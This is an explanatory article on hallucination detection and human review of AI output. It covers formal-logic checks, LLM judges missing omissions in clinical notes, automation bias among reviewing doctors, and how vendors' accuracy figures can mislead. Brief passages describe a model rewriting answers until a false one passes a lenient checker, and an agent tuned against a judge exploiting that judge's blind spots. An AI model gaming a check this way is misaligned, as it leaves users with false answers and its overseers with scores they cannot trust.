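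In long answers, a check based on uncertainty may miss false claims that follow other false claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied false claims in longer texts by four small models. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. A plausible explanation is that the model builds confidently on its own invention. A check that catches the first false claim can still stop the whole answer, but one that removes only the most uncertain claims may leave the later false ones in place.

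How well semantic entropy works also depends on the test. *BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BEACON's own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reached 0.825 in its best run. The low score for semantic entropy alone may partly reflect the questions used, since BEACON's developers chose the benchmark and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes semantic entropy as strong across a range of tasks.

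Some of the weakness comes from how the answers are grouped. Li and Du point out that the usual procedure assigns each answer to one group in turn, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. They let an answer belong partly to several groups, which gave more stable results when there were few samples. With both methods, the shop has to pay for several answers for each one it sends.

### Translating a policy into logic

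Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check that relies on formal proof. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (November 2025), also from AWS, repeated the accuracy figure.

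In the boots example, a language model first turns the returns policy into variables, such as the number of days since delivery, and rules that connect them, such as "if more than 30 days have passed, no refund is due". The shop's staff can inspect the rules and test them with sample questions. When the agent drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and the draft into a premise (35 days have passed) and a conclusion (a refund is due). A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree before the check gives a verdict on the claim.

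The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules. The main verdicts are:

- *Valid*: the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise.
- *Invalid*: the conclusion contradicts them, as a refund on day 35 would.
- *Satisfiable*: the conclusion could be true or false, for instance because the customer has not said when the boots arrived.

A solver can find cases that language models overlook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper on the product by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes a park with a complicated discount scheme. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can get in, and a chatbot says no. Admission costs her $35.75 without credits, but she can bring the cost down to $35.34 by buying credits at a reduced price, even though using them shrinks her senior discount. The solver found this option, while two Claude models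 from 2025 wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

### What the 99% measures

AWS did not name the test behind its figure in the August announcement. The closest published match is in the Amazon researchers' paper, whose first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, appeared three months later. It reports more than 99% "soundness", which the researchers define as

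soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The test used 563 answers about written policies, 377 correct and 186 incorrect, and ran each three times. Ten of the 1,689 decisions approved an incorrect answer, so soundness, the share of decisions that avoided this error, was 99.4%. The product confirmed the answer in only 169 of the 1,131 runs on correct answers (14.9%). Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

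The paper compares the product with several other methods, including a panel of three LLM judges, the claim checker MiniCheck, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
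| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% |
| MiniCheck | 195 | 954 | 88.5% |

Amazon's check made the fewest wrong approvals of these methods, which matters when approved answers go straight to customers. But soundness is a poor main measure, because a check that approves nothing scores 100%, and one that approves everything would score 98% in a service where only 2% of answers are false. Among the answers Amazon's check approved, 10 in 179 (5.6%) were wrong, although that share would be smaller in a service with fewer false answers.

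If the same rates applied to the 10,000 answers in the earlier example, the check would approve about four of the 200 false answers and about 1,460 of the 9,800 true ones. More than 8,300 true answers would need revision or a member of staff. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. Their position is reasonable, but a buyer couldn't tell from "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" that the check failed to confirm six in seven correct responses.

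The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, by removing or reversing conditions, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes. They also used policy rules that nobody had corrected by hand, which probably made the product's results worse.

When the solver cannot confirm an answer, the software can send it back to the language model with the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. If the check is lenient, however, the model may keep rewriting until a false answer passes. The researchers tested this with 14 questions whose answers were not in the source documents. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's check had approved one of the 14 answers, a panel of three LLM judges had approved nine, and a single LLM judge had approved all 14.

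### When the translation is wrong

The solver's proof applies to the translated rules and the translated answer. If either translation changes the meaning of the original text, the verdict can be wrong even when the logic is correct.

An and colleagues found such an error in a translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions. The automatic translation kept the rule without the exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger denied boarding could have a refund, the check reported that the situation was impossible. It did list the two conflicting rules, so a person could see what to correct.

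After several hours of such corrections, the share of correct answers it confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests. Only 18 of those tests involved a wrong answer, and a check that approved 15% of wrong answers would have about a 5% chance of approving none of them. The team had also used about two-thirds of the 62 tests while making the corrections.

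A check can wrongly approve an answer when its rules leave out a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

Some translation errors are hard to notice because they leave most verdicts unchanged. For example, a shop's policy might allow refunds for 30 days after delivery, while the translated rule counts from the date of purchase. Most test questions would give the same result either way, but a customer whose boots took two weeks to arrive would lose two weeks of her refund period. Having three models translate each answer does not catch this error, because all three use the same faulty rule. *LEANGUARD* (2026) points to work on a separate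 program that looks for translations that are wrong but produce the right verdict.

If a shop uploads an outdated returns page, the solver can prove that a refund on day 35 is valid. The check takes 5–15 seconds per answer on average and accepts only English. It reports a verdict but doesn't block answers, so the company using it must decide what to do with unconfirmed ones.

### Judges that overlook what is missing

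Checking every claim in a medical note cannot reveal an allergy that the note leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges detect such omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other either lacked a fact from the consultation (298 pairs) or contained an added or altered statement (202 pairs).

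Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and rated the notes. The versions differed in whether the judge also had to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When a statement had been added or altered, the judges ranked the faulty note below the complete version in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When information had been left out, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

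In a clinic, the judge has only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The best version of the judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also almost a third of the complete ones.

The judge detected omissions less reliably than false statements, probably because an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript. Rewording the judge's instructions helped little, whether done by hand or automatically by software. Letting the judge reason at greater length somewhat improved its detection of omissions, but it also improved its detection of false statements, so the gap remained.

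It worked better to have the software first list the facts that the transcript establishes, without looking at the note, and then check whether the note contains each one. This replaces the broad question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9%, wrongly flagged 6.2%, and cost about five cents per note.

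Even the better method missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. It did worst when a fact left out of one section still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section omitted a finding that the summary mentioned. It caught only four of 57 such cases.

In the study by Fox and colleagues, the successful method resembles the way the researchers built their test, which is an obvious weakness. They also listed facts from the transcript to create the notes. In their defence, they point out that a simpler fact-listing method with its own prompts ranked the pairs about as well. The team also selected ten disagreements between the fact-listing software and an ordinary judge for a physician to review. The physician sided with the software in all ten, but was one of the authors. The production judge from Composo, the authors' employer, scored 52% on omissions, little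 better than chance, and had been instructed not to count omissions as errors.

A hospital would have to reset the published threshold using a sample of its own notes, after people had determined which of those notes were complete. The long prompt scores notes out of ten, and the threshold flags any note that scores below ten. At least 90% of the complete notes in the test scored ten. Among notes from three commercial scribes, only 55.8% of those without a verified error scored ten, so the threshold would have flagged the other 44%.

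## Do the people who review the output catch the errors?

Automatic checks miss some false statements and most omissions, so catching the rest depends largely on the people who sign the notes and approve the drafted replies.

There is a good argument for relying on these reviewers. The doctor who signs a note took part in the consultation, so she knows whether she examined the patient's lungs. She can correct a false sentence in seconds. She is also legally responsible for the record, which gives her a reason to read it.

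Britain's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, accepts this argument. Its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), leaves a scribe outside the device rules if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review and correct. A product that saves its notes without review and orders follow-up tests on its own counts as a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians warns in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also object that doctors are not trained to judge the accuracy of these products.

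Some evidence supports the officials. *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. Doctors usually identified them, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall.

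Errors in scribe notes may be harder to catch because a language model's mistakes usually read well, whereas speech-recognition mistakes often leave sentences that make no sense. The cardiologists were also reporting hallucinations to researchers, which would have encouraged them to look for errors.

### Eighteen drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers more directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot,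 and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

Twenty doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix each error, Epocrates reports. On average, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and several others edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

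The experiment was small, and no real patients were waiting for replies. Every doctor received AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing their own replies. The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors were also failures to recognise danger, which may be harder to spot than invented facts, but a doctor who approves a draft is supposed to catch them.

Other studies have produced very different catch rates. In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues found published figures from about 25% to 92%. In the one comparison where physicians had to find planted omissions without the source document, they caught between a quarter and a third of them. The higher figures came from easier tasks.

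### What clinicians change

Clinics can easily count edits. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues obtained the scribe vendor's edit counts for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Doctors may leave a note unedited because they checked it and found nothing wrong, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. A low edit rate is also hard to interpret, because a doctor may be able to remove a false diagnosis of diabetes by changing only three words. Changes over time may be more informative. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes as an early sign that doctors have become less vigilant.

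*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 248 notes. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Adding words can fix an omission, but correcting a false statement normally requires deleting or replacing words. Either most of the drafts contained no false statements or the doctors missed them, and the word counts don't show which.

Clinicians correct some errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final versions of 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of the edited passages, 40% involved orders such as tests and procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines. One edit changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from a meaningless "one pump" to 500 mg. But comparing the two versions can't reveal errors that clinicians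 left in.

Editing may also fail to improve the substance of a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited the notes from simulated consultations with a diagnostic chatbot, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

None of these studies measures how many errors in scribe notes get past the doctor who signs them. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, found this gap throughout the published evidence on scribes, which is mostly about time and workload.

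### Why reviewers miss errors

A doctor writing a note has to recall the visit and decide what mattered. Raka and colleagues argue that reading a fluent draft takes less effort and encourages doctors to accept it quickly. Fox and colleagues give the example of a scribe that turned "yesterday" into a precise calendar date, and they suspect that readers would mistake the invented precision for care.

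*Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that busy clinicians review a note less closely when it looks "good enough", and that colleagues may copy the note's errors into later ones.

Reviewers also trust software more after it has been right many times. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

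| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the misleading cases wrong. Reading a mammogram differs from checking a note about a visit the clinician has just held, so these percentages don't carry over to scribes, though the effect may. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 error-free drafts in their simulation made the doctors less watchful. Fox and colleagues report that participants at an MHRA workshop described the same problem with scribes, saying that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

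Omissions are difficult to catch for a different reason. A false allergy may surprise the doctor who reads it, but the doctor can notice a missing one only by remembering it, perhaps after seeing 15 other patients.

### The errors that remain

If 10 drafts in 100 contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of them, four still go out. More generally,

serious errors sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)

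If reviewers caught only a third, as the doctors did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, six or seven of the ten would go out.

In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that the doctor considered a serious risk if uncorrected. At that rate, a clinic that writes 1,000 notes a week would have 53 seriously faulty drafts. If reviewers caught 60% of them, the clinic would still file about 21. The number of faulty drafts could be higher, because the Davis figure includes only errors that the doctors noticed.

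The formula also shows that reviewers' growing trust can cancel out improvements in the software. If a vendor cuts faulty drafts from ten in 100 to five, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of them instead of 60%, four faulty drafts still go out, the same number as before.

An automatic check before the human review should leave fewer errors, but it will help less if the software and the reviewer miss the same ones. Suppose a doctor catches 30% of omissions and software catches 37%, which is close to the best result in the paper on LLM judges. If their misses were independent, 44% of the omissions would remain (0.70 × 0.63). But both could easily miss an omission from one section of a note when the same fact appears in another.

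### Making errors easier to find

A doctor has no time to replay a 15-minute consultation to check one page of text. A link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would let her check a doubtful claim in seconds. But links wouldn't help her find omissions, which have no sentence to link from, or errors in sentences she doesn't doubt. Fox and colleagues note that how many errors reviewers catch depends partly on whether they have the source document beside them. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence for links.

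Some designs would highlight the passages the model is least certain about. This could expose guesses, but not the errors a model repeats with confidence, and readers might skim the unmarked text.

Shorter drafts leave less to check. The physicians who oversaw the diagnostic chatbot often cut down its long notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe, and one called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Trimming notes leaves less time for checking facts, but shorter drafts may leave out something important.

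Software can also refuse to file a note until a clinician confirms it, but the clinician can confirm it without reading it carefully. The doctors in the simulation had to send each reply themselves, and more than a third still sent each faulty draft unchanged. A specific question, such as "Did you examine the lungs?", might work better than a general approval button, as long as there are few enough questions that doctors read them. Published evaluations of scribes don't measure whether clinicians catch errors, so they can't show which of these designs works best.

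The evidence is more direct for a tool that looks for omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that gives clinicians a ranked list of facts that may be missing from a summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which software had made the suggestions. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. For a rival method based on an LLM judge, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the list contained at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, compared with 12 for the rival method.

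This shows that the suggestions were useful, but it doesn't show that clinicians who use the tool sign better summaries. The reader also has to consider ten suggestions to find about three that both clinicians would accept.

Fox and colleagues advise doctors to focus their checks on allergies and medicines, examinations that could not have happened, the patient's identity, the spoken diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out. Guo and colleagues also recommend a standard checklist, but neither group tested whether a checklist helps. A hospital could test one by planting errors in practice notes, which Raka and colleagues propose as a way to train new doctors.

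### The time it takes

Careful review uses up some of the time the software saves. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, in which those who adopted scribes spent an average of 13 fewer minutes in the records system per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours, that is 49 seconds per visit. The saving already accounts for the time these clinicians spent on review, so one more minute of checking per note would more than cancel it.

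Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved 94 minutes, or nearly six minutes per visit at the same pace. They have more time to review notes carefully, but less experience of what an accurate note should contain.

AI drafts seem to save more time when only reading is counted. The emergency-department study estimates that reading its 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, while typing the final notes would take 17.4 hours. The reading estimate implies about 240 words a minute, which seems too fast to check each statement against memory. Typing the 18,140 words that the doctors added would take another 5.8 hours at the study's typing speed. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that pace, editing 248 drafts would take 18.6 hours, longer than the estimate for typing the final notes. The comparison is rough because the notes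 differed and the typing estimate leaves out time to think.

The benefit is less clear for drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time. These clinicians could ignore drafts they distrusted, which may partly explain why they seem more cautious than the doctors in the simulation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a research team that still plans to measure how long doctors spend on such edits.

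### Customers without a reviewer

A customer who chats with an autonomous support agent has no such reviewer. She is the first person to read the answer, and she usually asked because she didn't know the rule. A shop could have staff approve replies about refunds and let the agent answer other questions alone. Those employees might also grow careless after a long run of correct drafts, but they would know the refund period. If staff only read a sample of conversations afterwards, they can correct the help centre, but the customer may already have acted on the false answer.

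## What do vendors' reliability figures show?

A shop that lets an agent answer customers without a reviewer has to decide beforehand whether it is accurate enough, and often the only evidence is the vendor's own figure. That figure can be honest and still mislead a buyer who doesn't know how the vendor arrived at it. Five questions help:

- *Errors per what?* If 1% of sentences contain an error, about a quarter of 29-sentence notes will contain at least one.
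- *Who judged the answers?* In the audit of three scribes by Fox and colleagues, one model found errors in 27.8% of notes when told to reject doubtful cases, and in 96.5% when told to uphold anything worth correcting.
- *On which sample?* An agent will do better on questions its help centre covers than on everything customers ask.
- *Compared with what?* "Half as many errors" could mean 20% instead of 40%.
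- *With what margin of error?* A perfect result on 100 answers is much weaker evidence than a perfect result on 10,000.

The buyer should also check whether the figure measures answers. Amazon's "up to 99%" and Abridge's 97% measure the performance of software that checks text, so neither gives the share of answers that are false.

### Intercom's 99.9%

According to Roche's *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates* (2026), Intercom had renamed itself Fin, after its support agent, by June 2026. Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* displays "99.9%" directly above a line about the agent's "industry-low hallucination rate". Intercom presumably means that 99.9% of some unit is free of hallucinations, but it doesn't give the unit, sample or method beside the figure.

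The number is also older than the models Fin now runs on. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an "answer accuracy of 99.9%" for Fin 2, which had just switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude. Intercom has since replaced Claude with its own model, Apex, and then with a second version of Apex. If each change reduced hallucinations, a new measurement should have given a different figure, so the unchanged 99.9% looks more like a round marketing figure than a recent result.

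An answer can also be inaccurate without being hallucinated, for example if it faithfully repeats an outdated page. A hallucination rate depends on whether the vendor counts answers or conversations. If each conversation contains four answers and each answer has a 0.1% chance of a hallucination, about 0.4% of conversations will contain one. Including replies such as "I don't know" in the total would lower the rate, because they rarely assert anything false.

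Even a 0.1% error rate would produce many errors at Intercom's scale. Fin resolves two million customer issues a week, according to The AI Economy's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform*. If 0.1% of those resolutions rested on a false answer, there would be 2,000 such cases a week, or about 100,000 a year. At the same rate, a shop with 500 conversations a week would see one every two weeks on average.

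Intercom's research suggests how it might count hallucinations. The hallucination checker that Fin described in 2025 grades each answer as having no hallucination, a low-severity one or a high-severity one. "Low" covers very minor extrapolations and "extremely reasonable assumptions", while "high" covers any statement the sources don't support. A rate that includes only high-severity hallucinations will be lower than one that includes both kinds.

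The same research reports a test on 148 known hallucinations. The software removed 75% of them and passed 19% of the cases to staff. In the other 6%, the model reworded the false sentence and the checker missed it. With only 148 cases, the true share that the checker misses could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%. Intercom collected the cases from customer feedback and from answers that the checker had flagged, so the test left out errors that neither customers nor the checker had noticed. The test does not measure how often hallucinations occur, and Intercom says only that they are rare.

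Intercom's advice to buyers is stricter than its advertising. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy* criticises vendors who claim low hallucination rates "without explaining how those are measured", a criticism that also applies to Intercom's own 99.9% figure. The guide estimates that leading agents are factually correct 95–99% of the time and that advanced systems hallucinate in less than 1% of responses. It cites no studies for these estimates, but a buyer could reasonably ask Intercom how 99.9% accuracy fits with the 95–99% range.

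### "65% fewer" than which model?

When Intercom launched Apex 1.0 in 2026, it claimed that the model produced 65% fewer hallucinations than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Reports differ on which version of Sonnet Intercom used for the comparison. VentureBeat, which received the benchmark results from Intercom, names Sonnet 4.6, while The AI Economy names Sonnet 4.0.

Sonnet 4.6 is almost certainly the correct model for the hallucination comparison. Fin's page for developers and its earlier description of its engine both name it. The AI Economy compares resolution rates with Sonnet 4.6 but hallucinations with 4.0 in the same sentence, which suggests a slip. The mix-up is understandable because Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0 in Fin, according to Intercom's announcement of Apex. Existing customers would need a comparison with 4.0 to see how much their own agent had improved.

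Neither version of the claim includes a base rate, which is the share of the rival's answers that contained hallucinations. The table shows the effect of a 65% reduction at three possible base rates, assuming two million conversations with one answer each.

| Rival's hallucination rate | Rate after a 65% reduction | False answers in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 70,000 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 7,000 |
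| 0.1% | 0.035% | 700 |

A shop might reject the first system and accept the third, although "65% fewer" describes both. The buyer would also need to know whether Intercom gave both models the same documents and whether it adjusted the instructions to suit one of them.

The newer claim, that Apex 2.0 produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0, has the same gap. The two figures can be multiplied only if Intercom used the same definition of hallucination and comparable questions in both tests, which readers can't check because it has not published either test. Multiplying them would give Apex 2.0 about 29% as many hallucinations as Sonnet 4.6 (0.35 × 0.835).

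The definition may not have stayed the same. Fin states in its description of its models that Apex for Procedures, a version for multi-step requests, produces 37% fewer hallucinations than Sonnet 5. Further down the same page, Fin writes that it produces 37% fewer "major hallucinations". The second claim could be true and the first false if the system made fewer major errors but more minor ones.

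### A resolved conversation can contain a false answer

Intercom publishes much more about resolution than about hallucination. According to VentureBeat, Fin's average resolution rate was 23% at launch and had reached 67% by the time Apex appeared. Intercom now advertises 76%. These figures can help estimate staffing costs, but a conversation can count as resolved even if the customer simply leaves.

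The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 questions, and customers accept 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones.

| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 700 | 890 |
| False answers | 10 | 110 |
| Passed to staff | 290 | 0 |
| Resolution rate | 63.8% | 88.9% |
| False answers counted as resolved | 8 | 88 |

The bold agent has a much higher resolution rate but gives 11 times as many false answers. A company that chose by resolution rate alone would pick the wrong agent for refund questions.

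Intercom co-founder Des Traynor told Fortune that the company compared models over "millions of answers" and picked Claude because it had the highest resolution rate. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* treated accuracy and resolution as one result when it announced that Fin could "accurately" answer and resolve over half of customers' questions. For Apex, however, Intercom reports hallucination separately.

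The buyers' guide acknowledges that resolution rates are often overstated. It estimates that deflection rates, which count every customer who never reaches an employee, are 20 to 30 percentage points higher than true resolution rates. It recommends checking whether customers come back within 24 to 48 hours. This check would catch a failed password reset but miss many false policy answers. For example, a customer told on day 10 that she has 60 days to return her boots may not discover the mistake until day 45.

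Customer ratings are also a weak measure of accuracy, because customers can judge tone and speed far better than they can judge whether a stated rule is true. A testimonial on Intercom's product page reports a score of 75% from Fin's automatic grading and 95% from customers' ratings, though the two scores may cover different conversations.

A percentage improvement is also ambiguous when the measure is itself a percentage. Roche reports a 24.5% improvement in resolution rates for Fin's telephone agent. If the old rate was 40%, a relative improvement would make the new rate about 50%, while an improvement of 24.5 percentage points would make it 64.5%.

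### LinkedIn's 100 conversations

LinkedIn has published much more of its method than Intercom has. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, from August 2026, reports that three simpler set-ups hallucinated in 4.8–6.2% of responses, while the full support agent did so in less than 0.1%. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained even one unsupported factual claim. The full agent also gave complete answers more often (87.8%, against 75–79%), so it did not reach the low rate by saying less.

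LinkedIn ran a sample of 100 past support interactions several times each. The published rate is given without a margin of error, and 100 interactions are too few to establish a rate of 0.1%.

A simple calculation shows why. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p, which gives the 95% upper limit:

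p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials the limit is 2.95%, because if the true rate were any higher, 100 trials without an error would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger samples the limit is very close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, so that they would not conclude that a new operation was safe because they had not yet had a disaster with it.

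| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 200 | about 1.5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% |

LinkedIn would therefore need about 3,000 independent interactions without a hallucination to support its figure. With one hallucination, it would need about 4,700. Intercom's guide suggests auditing at least 200 responses, but 200 would be too few to confirm even the guide's own category of "less than 1%".

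Running each interaction several times shows whether the agent's answers vary, but reveals little about how it handles questions outside the test set. Ten runs of 100 questions produce 1,000 responses, but these are less informative than responses to 1,000 different questions, because an agent that has the right article for a question will probably answer it correctly every time.

LinkedIn's data are good evidence that its changes reduced the hallucinations its judge could detect, but weak evidence that the remaining rate is 0.1% rather than 1% or 2%. If the system still hallucinated in 5% of responses, it would have only a 0.6% chance of giving 100 independent answers without a hallucination (0.95¹⁰⁰).

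The same arithmetic applies to any subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If 60 of 3,000 faultless conversations concerned refunds, the upper limit on the error rate for refund questions is 5%, not 0.1%. The same review notes that drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A support vendor that estimates its error rate from complaints makes the same mistake, since most customers who believe a false answer never complain.

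LinkedIn also tested the new system on live traffic for two weeks, in more than 88,000 conversations about product questions and technical problems. The share resolved without human help rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, an increase of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that the system increased self-service, but LinkedIn did not measure how many of the live answers were true.

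### Correcting for the judge

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study finds no harm, readers ask how many patients it covered and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For LinkedIn's result, the thoroughness of the check depends on how well GPT-4.1, a language model, graded the responses.

LinkedIn compared the full automatic evaluation with human labels on 100 support chats and found 87% agreement. That is not far below the 92% agreement among the three human reviewers, who did not know which system had produced each answer. But overall agreement doesn't measure how many hallucinations the evaluation misses. If five of the 100 chats contained a hallucination, an evaluation that missed all five and made eight other mistakes would also score 87%.

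To correct a measured rate, a vendor needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags some answers correctly and others by mistake:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge finds 60% of errors and raises no false alarms. If it flags 1% of answers, the true error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. But if the judge also flags 1% of error-free answers, the true error rate would be zero, because false alarms could account for every flag.

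Rogan and Gladen devised the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a margin of error that covers both the test and the human-checked sample used to measure the judge. The human-checked sample often limits the precision of the result. In one of the paper's examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and approves 30% of the answers it grades. Even with unlimited machine-graded answers, the vendor would need people to check about 200 examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of about that width is too wide to measure a rate of 0.1%.

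When errors are very rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small mistake about the judge's specificity has a large effect on the estimated error rate. A vendor can remove the false alarms by having people check every flagged answer, but this won't catch the errors the judge missed, because nobody checks the unflagged answers.

LinkedIn has not published what share of hallucinations its judge detects. If the judge detected 60%, finding none in 100 independent responses would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The rates for the simpler set-ups would also be higher than reported, perhaps 8–10%, so there would still be an improvement.

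It would be a bigger problem if the judge missed a larger share of errors in one system than in another. LinkedIn uses GPT-4.1 to score candidate instructions while it improves the agent, which could favour instructions that prevent the errors GPT-4.1 detects but not the ones it misses. The judge would then miss a larger share of the improved agent's errors than of a basic system's, and its scores would exaggerate the improvement.

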